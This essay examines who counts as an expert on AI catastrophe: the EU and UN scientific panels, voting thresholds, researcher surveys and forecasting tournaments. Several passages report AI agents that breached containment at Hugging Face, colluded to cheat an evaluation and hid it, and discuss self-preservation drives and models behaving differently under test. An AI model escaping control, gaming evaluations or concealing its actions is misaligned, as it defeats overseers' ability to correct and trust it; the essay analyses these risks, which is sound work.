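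The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which opened in June, set out what counted as expertise. Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Some of these areas bear directly on catastrophe, such as the estimation of risks, or emergent dangers like loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. Others are less directly related, such as methods of measuring how much computing power went into a model. Because one area was enough, an expert on measuring computing power can vote on whether a model might escape human control.

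Candidates applied with a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a public authority attesting to their expertise, and the Commission could ask for publications later. Candidates did not have to show in the application whether their earlier judgments about AI had turned out to be right.

The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The Commission's list of members includes at least one national of every EU country, and seven countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, have the maximum of three. Germany has about 150 times Malta's population but only three times as many members. Eleven members come from outside the EU and its three partner countries, one fewer than the rules allow. They include two Americans, two Canadians and a Chinese national. Most members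 work at universities, and ten belong to ELLIS, a network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Jakub Growiec, who co-wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, is a member of the panel.

### What an alert can set in motion

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU as a whole or meets the Act's conditions for counting as a systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

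The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting when it has all the information it asked for. Under *Article 91*, also in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can request documents from the company. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 93*, it can request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The AI Office can also close the alert without acting.

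The panel therefore has somewhat more power than an ordinary adviser, because it can force officials to decide by a deadline, but much less than a veto would give it, because it can't determine what they decide. It is also unclear whether an alert could be used against a planned training run, since the grounds for an alert concern a model.

On the EU panel, stronger measures need the support of more members. Three members can ask the chair for a public hearing with outside parties. A third of the members, or 20 out of 60, can authorise a request for a company's internal documents, though the AI Office may refuse the request. An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31. If 25 members thought a model might soon escape control and 35 disagreed, the 25 could try to get the company's documents but could not issue an alert.

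In its early work, the panel has mostly helped officials ask questions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed safety incidents. The panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October and then, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from both companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

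### Forty experts for the United Nations

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider subject than the EU's panel and has less power. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 to write annual reports that summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 to the General Assembly.

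The United States asked for a recorded vote, which took place on 12 February 2026. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 states voted for the 40 candidates, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American representative objected to the panel itself, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee. Its representative said that the nominee had close links with Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest.

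Iran wanted the panel to listen to developing countries, and China wanted it to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The British request seems the most useful for a panel on AI risk, because readers need to know whether a cautious sentence reflects consensus or a compromise between members who strongly disagree.

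These speakers talked about the UN's mandate, conflicts of interest and representation, which affect whether people can accept the panel. None of them argued that its 40 members might be bad at judging the dangers of AI. A majority of 117 to 2 would not satisfy Estlund's acceptability requirement if the panel had power over anyone, but it only gives advice. The American objection may matter more in practice, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American and the US government is best placed to act on the panel's findings.

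On 21 September 2026, the panel published an advance version, without final editing, of its first thematic brief, which covers the Hugging Face incident. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its simpler reading of the incident is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. Its more worrying reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

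The difference between the readings matters for what should happen next. According to the brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, an AI system that fails because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but one that pursues a goal its user did not intend may get worse, because better planning helps it reach the wrong goal. The panel thinks the incident is of the second kind, since the agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and went to great lengths to conceal it.

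A smaller failure like this one could give experts some of the feedback they have lacked, but it probably won't settle their dispute soon. Someone who expects catastrophe can point to agents that escaped a test and hid the evidence, while someone who doesn't can point out that people noticed and stopped them. In the brief, the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. This is reasonable for a scientific summary, but it means the panel made no forecast that could later show whether its members judge the danger well.

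### What the criteria measure

A PhD and a strong publication record show that other researchers think highly of someone's work. On Goldman's account of credentials, their approval is weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophe. Roger Cooke's work on weighting experts by their answers to test questions also suggests that professional status is a poor guide to accuracy.

The EU's conditions require members to be able to work accurately, but the call does not explain how a candidate should demonstrate this. Someone who had published many badly mistaken forecasts could have met every formal condition, and someone with an excellent forecasting record but no PhD or scientific reputation would probably have failed.

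Independence is a different kind of criterion, because it removes a possible source of error without adding knowledge. The EU's rule covers only ties to AI providers. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, runs The Future Society, a policy organisation that, as Uuk reports, joined an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on the most advanced AI. This is no reason to doubt his honesty, and a salary from an AI company is probably a stronger incentive than a view about policy. But a citizen who thinks people exaggerate the danger could reasonably say the rule screens out interests on only one side.

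The quotas for nationality and gender have little to do with accuracy. They could make the panel less accurate if they forced the Commission to turn down better judges, but the applications contained so little evidence about accuracy that nobody can tell whether this happened. The quotas make the panel easier to accept, since no country can complain that a few large states chose all the experts. They may also bring in people with different experience, which can help a group notice mistakes.

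The Act, the regulation and the call do not require a balance of opinions about the risk. Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy is on the list, but people with either man's view would have had the same formal standing, and the Commission could have chosen 60 people who all agreed with one of them without breaking a rule.

Some members of the two panels have publicly emphasised different aspects of the danger. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms* reports that Moës and Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI and is also on the EU's panel, said there had been no major catastrophe so far because of luck, or because the models were pursuing very specific objectives. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that members of the UN panel criticised alarming language. Joelle Barral, an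 executive at the AI company Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained that people treat the danger either as killer robots or as nothing at all. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

These remarks are compatible, because someone can think the world has been lucky and still dislike apocalyptic language. But if either panel had to vote on stopping a model, the result could depend on which attitude was more common among its members.

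The criteria are better suited to most of the EU panel's work. Its members help design tests of what models can do, advise on which models need stricter rules, and develop templates for companies. Researchers get feedback on at least some of this work. For example, if a test indicates that a model can't break into a computer system and the model then does so, researchers can see that the test was wrong. A strong research record is therefore decent evidence that someone can help design such tests.

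### The cost of excluding company staff

Unlike outsiders, people at the leading AI companies see models before release and know which safeguards have failed in internal tests. The EU excludes from its panel anyone who works for a provider or has a contract with one at any point from their application to the end of their term. The UN has no equivalent rule, as Barral's membership shows.

The EU's rule would have excluded some prominent people on both sides of the debate. LeCun, for example, still worked at Meta when applications closed in September 2025. The rule also excludes company employees who are very worried about their own products. It does not exclude former employees, because candidates only had to declare jobs, consulting and research funding from the previous five years. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, are members. But former employees' knowledge of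 the newest models quickly goes out of date.

Whether exclusion makes a panel more accurate depends partly on its size. Suppose that people inside companies tend to underestimate a risk by a factor of ten, because their income depends on the technology, and that their estimates otherwise vary only a little. Outsiders have no shared bias, but they know less, so their estimates vary more. One can measure errors in powers of ten, so that a tenfold underestimate is an error of 1. The average squared error of a group's mean estimate is then

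bias² + (standard deviation)² / n

where n is the number of people, if their individual errors are independent. Let the standard deviation be 0.5 for insiders and 1.5 for outsiders. A single insider has an average squared error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and a single outsider has 2.25, so a minister who can consult only one person should choose the insider. With ten people in each group, the figures are 1 + 0.025 = 1.025 for the insiders and 0.225 for the outsiders. The outsiders' random errors mostly cancel out, while the insiders' shared bias remains.

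These numbers are invented, and the real bias could be smaller or go the other way. The example also assumes that outsiders make independent errors, which is doubtful when many come from the same academic circles and most of what they know about the newest models comes from the companies. Uuk's summary of the letter that The Future Society joined includes the complaint that the strictest duties under the AI Act rest on the companies' own declarations. If outsiders all rely on the same incomplete reports, adding more outsiders will not remove the resulting error.

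The panel's right to request company documents is meant to reduce this problem, but the AI Office has to agree that a request is necessary and proportionate. Only the member in charge of the task and the contributors can see the documents, so when voting on an alert, the other members would have to rely on what those few people are allowed to tell them.

Company employees can also give evidence without having a vote. The EU's panel can hold hearings with outside parties and must publish the conclusions, so it could question a company's safety researchers without making them members. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI companies to engage with the UN panel's work. Involving them this way seems better than excluding them or giving them seats, though employees may be afraid to criticise their employer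 at a public hearing.

### Who may inspect a model

Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint experts to inspect a company's AI model, a more specific job than advising on risk. These experts can receive access to the model and its source code. The Commission may choose members of the scientific panel, but it must then check that the inspection would not compromise their other work for the panel. The credentials that earned these members their seats also help to qualify them as inspectors.

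The criteria do not require panel members to have inspected an advanced model or found a serious fault in one. The Commission is supposed to match people to tasks by expertise, so it would presumably not assign a lawyer to review source code. But the formal requirements would allow it to assign a distinguished machine learning researcher who is bad at finding hidden faults.

Inspectors could take a much better test than experts on catastrophe can. An examiner could train a model to have a hidden fault, such as behaving differently when it detects a test, and see which candidates find it. The examiner would know the right answer and could repeat the test with different faults. A high score would not prove that a candidate could find every dangerous fault, particularly one that no examiner had thought of, but it would give the public better evidence of their ability than a list of publications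 does. The test would also be fairly easy to justify to a company or citizen who doubted the inspectors, because anyone could see what they had found and missed.

### Jeffrey's defence of limited epistocracy

Some philosophers would give expert bodies much more power than either panel has. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Anne Jeffrey defends "limited epistocracy", in which expert institutions rule within their area of expertise. She thinks elected politicians and ordinary citizens can't be expected to master subjects such as epidemics and climate change, and that established institutions can respond to emergencies faster than a democracy can.

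Jeffrey's "specialized institution" must meet three conditions. It must have the best available knowledge of a subject that is not mainly political, and non-experts must be unable to work out that knowledge for themselves. People must have good reason to believe it on that subject. Finally, its decisions must bind citizens and be backed by the state's coercive power. She explicitly excludes bodies that only make recommendations to elected officials, because the officials still decide.

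Jeffrey also thinks that the institution's authority must come from its expertise. The EU's chemicals agency can effectively ban farmers from using certain fertilisers, but it may not meet this condition, because elected politicians gave it that power. Her favourite real example is the World Trade Organization's ruling on the EU's ban on seal products, which she thinks was authoritative because the organisation was the expert body. This is debatable, since the organisation's power comes from treaties that its member states signed. Her hypothetical example, set in the United States, is clearer. There, a president or governor has to declare an emergency before the federal disaster agency can use its powers. Jeffrey imagines merging the agency with the National Weather Service, so that the forecasters' own finding of an emergency would trigger those powers automatically.

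Jeffrey argues that limited epistocracy avoids the usual dispute over who the experts are. It is hard to agree on who has political wisdom, but scientific communities already have standards for judging their members, and most other people trust those standards. She also thinks limited epistocracy can meet a requirement like Estlund's. An environmental agency free from political pressure would act on the best scientific evidence, and she counts the view that climate science is bogus as unqualified.

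Neither AI panel is a specialized institution in Jeffrey's sense. They can't bind anyone, and the Commission and the General Assembly appoint their members. By her definition, the EU's arrangement is still democratic, because officials who answer to elected politicians decide what to do about an alert. The EU could turn its panel into a specialized institution by making an alert automatically remove a model from the market until the panel was satisfied. This would prevent the Commission from ignoring an alert for commercial or diplomatic reasons, which is a danger when the companies and their government are powerful.

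But her argument is much weaker for AI catastrophe than for hurricanes. Storms arrive every year, so forecasters and the public can compare warnings with what happened. Experts on AI catastrophe have no such record of tested warnings. Jeffrey also accepts that disagreement among scientists in a field can give people a reason not to believe an expert. So a citizen who doubts the panel's estimate of the risk would not be like someone who rejects climate science.

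An automatic alert would also make appointments very important. If 28 of the 60 members wanted a model off the market, replacing three of the others at the end of the two-year term could produce the 31 votes needed. Jeffrey would probably answer that the scientific community should choose the members, as she suggests for the heads of American agencies. But AI researchers would first have to agree on which of them belong to the relevant community.

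Jeffrey worries most that her own proposal would leave citizens with nothing to do except believe and obey. She compares them to students whose laboratory director rightly thinks their project will fail but can't explain why in terms they understand. Her political example is the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, when some people resisted official health measures because they valued their religious practices and burial customs more than the measures allowed for.

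Her solution is for an expert institution to offer people more than one way to comply. Its instructions should take the form "do A if you hold these values, or B if you hold those", where neither A nor B requires people to give up their reasonable basic commitments. A climate body might limit each person's emissions and let people either fly less or pay for carbon removal. The experts would decide the facts while citizens chose according to their values.

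This works for carbon because a limit on total emissions can be divided among millions of people, each of whom can comply in a different way. A decision about a dangerous training run can't be divided like that. One citizen might accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress and another no more than 0.1 percent, but both would face the same risk. An expert body could still offer the company choices, such as training a smaller model or letting inspectors monitor the larger one, but everyone else would have to accept whichever option the company chose.

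## Surveys of published AI researchers

The EU and the UN chose the members of their panels one by one. A simpler criterion would count as competent everyone who has published in a major AI conference or journal. Nobody would then have to judge individuals. Several groups have already surveyed researchers who meet this criterion, so it is possible to see how much they agree and roughly what they would decide.

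Katja Grace and the research organisation AI Impacts have run these surveys since 2016. In 2023, they wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly all respondents estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly all also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

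| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, once machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

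Disaster through loss of control is one kind of disaster from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances overall, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because different people answered the two questions and chance could explain the gap between 47 and 51 percent. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

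Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of AI progress, a subject closer to the researchers' own work. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Researchers who were asked when the chance would reach 50 percent put the task milestone 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by particular years, and their answers implied that it was 34 years away.

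In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys (2025), Grace accepts that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and differ so much that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, but she adds that this doesn't show how good their combined judgment is. She also discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this undermines her results, because someone who means 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Her argument seems right about the median, but it doesn't show which way of asking produces better estimates.

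Survey results also depend on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continued as usual. That sounds far more alarming than Grace's results, but a loss of more than 100 billion dollars could count as a catastrophe.

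### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, although the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the average estimate was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes quartiles showing that a quarter gave 1 percent or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

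If published authors voted on whether AI development should continue, small details of the rules could decide the result. If each voted to stop it at a risk of 10 percent or more, 51 percent would vote to stop. If each voted to stop it only at a risk *above* 10 percent, everyone whose survey answer was exactly 10 percent would switch sides, and the result would almost certainly be reversed. An official who used the group's estimate instead would have to choose between the average and the median, which differ by almost a factor of two. Restricting the vote to senior authors probably wouldn't help, because Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

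The researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current pace, although 72 percent wanted more safety research. A newer but much smaller poll points to a similar division. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40 percent of 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, while almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Cybernews used a weaker criterion for who counted as a researcher, because it included people who had only posted preprints, which are papers not yet reviewed by a journal or conference.

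One of Hanania's readers argues that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance call for much the same response, lowering the risk by several orders of magnitude. If so, the disagreement among researchers matters less than it seems, at least among the three-quarters who gave 1 percent or more. Another reader points out that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI. If they do, their low estimates are not a reason to forgo regulation.

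Grace makes a modest claim for the surveys. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, even if the estimates are inaccurate.

### Who replies and who is missing

When nine in ten people ignore an invitation, the result may depend on who bothers to reply. Paul Christiano gave a simple example in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results. Suppose that researchers who worry about the risk are three times as likely to reply as those who don't. If the true share of worried researchers is p, their share among the replies is

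3p / (1 + 2p)

A 40 percent share among the replies would then mean a true share of about 20 percent. On the same assumption, the 51 percent in the latest survey would mean about 26 percent, and the true median would be below 10 percent.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that the bias is smaller than this. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Most importantly, people who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else. People who had attended university in Asia replied less often but gave higher estimates, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result.

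Who takes part in a survey can greatly affect the results when organisers don't try to control selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the audience answered almost the same question as Grace's respondents. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress probably explain some of the gap, but people who come to a talk on AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

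The publication criterion also misses people who know a lot, and a better response rate would not fix this. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less in the venues from which Grace's team drew its list. As companies become more secretive, the criterion becomes worse at finding people with first-hand knowledge of the newest models.

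Interviews can reach some of these people, but only by giving up the neutral rule for choosing participants. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative because safety teams are overrepresented.

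### What the researchers know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether differences in researchers' knowledge of AI safety explain their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10 percent. To qualify, people needed at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

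The respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four safety concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Concept | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
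| Markov random fields | A way to model many variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

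Instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, is central to many arguments for catastrophic risk. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess are both more likely to succeed if nobody switches them off and if they have more computing power. Growiec and Prettner list four such sub-goals: self-preservation (including keeping one's goals intact), acquiring resources, efficiency, and curiosity. If the argument is right, a sufficiently capable system might resist people's attempts to control it even if it had no hostility towards them.

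Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, however, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16 percent presumably knew a little. So more than a third had heard of the idea, though strikingly few knew it well.

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Field describes two views, based on answers that tended to go together. On the "controllable tool" view, AI systems will not have goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who leaned towards the tool view tended to be less familiar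 with the safety concepts. For example, 41 percent of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew it well or fairly well.

The two views are less distinct than this suggests. Field measured correlations between answers, which don't divide people into two groups. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both, assuming the same people rated both statements. Someone can consistently think that a danger is real and that other people exaggerate it.

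### Does knowledge produce concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, a test of safety concepts might identify better judges of the risk. But unfamiliarity and scepticism could be correlated for other reasons.

Learning the arguments may make people more concerned. Field ran a small test of this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and a news story that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence either way, because only 87 people got past the reading and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

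Concern about AI may lead people to learn about it, since those who already fear AI have a reason to read about scalable oversight and those who think the fear is silly do not. People who know what "ascendant" and "trine" mean are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this isn't evidence that astrology works. People who understood exponential growth probably worried about COVID-19 earlier than others did, and they were right. So a correlation between vocabulary and belief does not show whether the belief is true.

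*The terms may be specific to safety researchers.* A sceptic may know an idea without knowing safety researchers' name for it, and Field's results suggest that this happens. Although 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. So at least 14 percent accepted one of the concept's main conclusions despite having at most heard of the term.

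A few members of that camp could produce much of the correlation. Field's averages for the safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. On the five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. Suppose a fraction f of a sample differs from everyone else by a standard deviations on one question and by b on another, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between the two answers then has the size

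f(1 − f) × a × b

Here f is about 7/87 and a is about 1.4. If nearly all the safety researchers knew instrumental convergence well, b might be about 2. The formula then gives 0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 2, or about 0.21. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated. So seven people, most of whom probably came from one fellowship programme, might account for nearly all of that correlation, even if knowing the term made no difference among the rest.

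In Grace's larger survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who had thought little about them. This is consistent with knowledge slightly increasing concern, or the reverse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most sceptics would change their minds if they studied the subject.

All of Field's familiarity figures are also self-reported. Some people claim to know things they don't, and careful ones may understate what they know. Adding a made-up concept to the list would have shown how many respondents claimed to know it. A test with right and wrong answers would be better still, but it would have to be written first.

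### The syllabus problem

The choice of questions on a competence test can partly determine its result. The most worried respondents in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine learning than others did, and the least worried knew less about AI safety. People who passed an exam on safety concepts would therefore hold different views of the risk from people who passed an exam on machine learning.

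Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers think the risk of catastrophe is serious and 60 do not. If an exam on safety concepts passes half of the worried researchers and a quarter of the others, 20 worried researchers and 15 others pass, giving the worried a majority of 57 percent. If an exam on machine learning instead passes half of the worried researchers and 70 percent of the others, 20 worried researchers and 42 others pass, and the worried are a minority of 32 percent. These pass rates are invented and are more extreme than Field's correlations would support. But they show how an exam's author could change the outcome of a vote, even unintentionally, without asking anyone's opinion about the risk.

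Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from the failures of present systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems, using thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Machine learning is the more useful subject to test if future systems will be much like today's, but if they will be very different, it matters more whether someone has thought carefully about instrumental convergence. Whoever sets the test has to take a position on how different future systems will be, which is a large part of what the experts disagree about.

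Requiring publication in AI venues favors certain kinds of knowledge, as an exam syllabus does. Reviewers at machine learning conferences mostly ask whether a paper adds something new to machine learning, so the people who qualify are good at making such contributions. Someone who has studied how to control advanced AI for ten years but has published only reports and essays does not qualify. A safety researcher could object to this criterion as reasonably as a machine learning researcher could object to an exam on coherent extrapolated volition. Both objections would count under Estlund's requirement, because people can see in advance how each test affects who qualifies.

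Testing people on both subjects would exclude those who know only one side of the debate, which seems an improvement. But the examiners would still have to set a pass mark for each subject, and raising either one would shift the balance of opinion among those who pass. A demanding exam might also leave very few people, since only 21 percent of Field's respondents claimed to know instrumental convergence at least fairly well.

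Another remedy is to let worried and unworried researchers write the exam together, with each side able to strike out questions it considers unfair. They could probably agree on many questions about how current models work, and even on some about what the safety arguments claim. A sceptic can describe instrumental convergence accurately without believing that it will happen. But the two sides could not agree on whether it will happen, so graders could not mark anyone right or wrong on the question that matters most for a decision about catastrophe. An exam for voters would have the same problem. Forecasting questions avoid some of it, because their answers can be checked against what happens.

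## Forecasting scores and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether an AI system will win a gold medal at next year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Once the answers are known, a formula scores each person's probabilities. These scores provide the track record that Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence, and no examiner has to decide which opinions are sensible.

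Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used forecasting tournaments to find "superforecasters", people who predicted much more accurately than most. Superforecasters earned their records mainly on questions about geopolitics and economics that would be resolved within about two years. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, researchers compared superforecasters' judgments of the greatest dangers to humanity with those of specialists.

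### How to score a forecast

The best-known formula is the Brier score. If someone gives an event the probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20 percent chance. Her expected penalty is

0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²

If she says 20 percent, this comes to 0.16. If she says 0 or 40 percent, it comes to 0.20. In general, someone who believes the probability is p and reports q can expect a penalty of

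p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking formulas lack it, such as a penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. If she thinks the event has one chance in five, her expected penalty under that formula is 0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q, or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is smallest when q is zero, so she would do best to call the event impossible.

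Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, isn't enough for a good score. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.25. Another forecaster, who says 80 percent for the five that happen and 20 percent for the five that don't, is less well calibrated because she is too cautious, but her average penalty is 0.04.

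The Brier score is a weak test of forecasts about rare events. If a disaster has a 3 percent chance, a forecaster who always says zero will score only 0.0009 worse per question, on average, than one who says 3 percent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5, a gap more than twenty times as large. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is harsher. Its penalty is −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A forecaster who calls a disaster impossible therefore gets an infinite penalty, but only if the disaster happens.

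### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology. Some accounts reverse these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI catastrophe, so there must have been more than 80. Analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, so the experts qualified on much the same kind of evidence as the members of the EU's panel.

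Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed them in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart, and could revise them.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and could revise again.
4. Each merged team read the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could revise once more.

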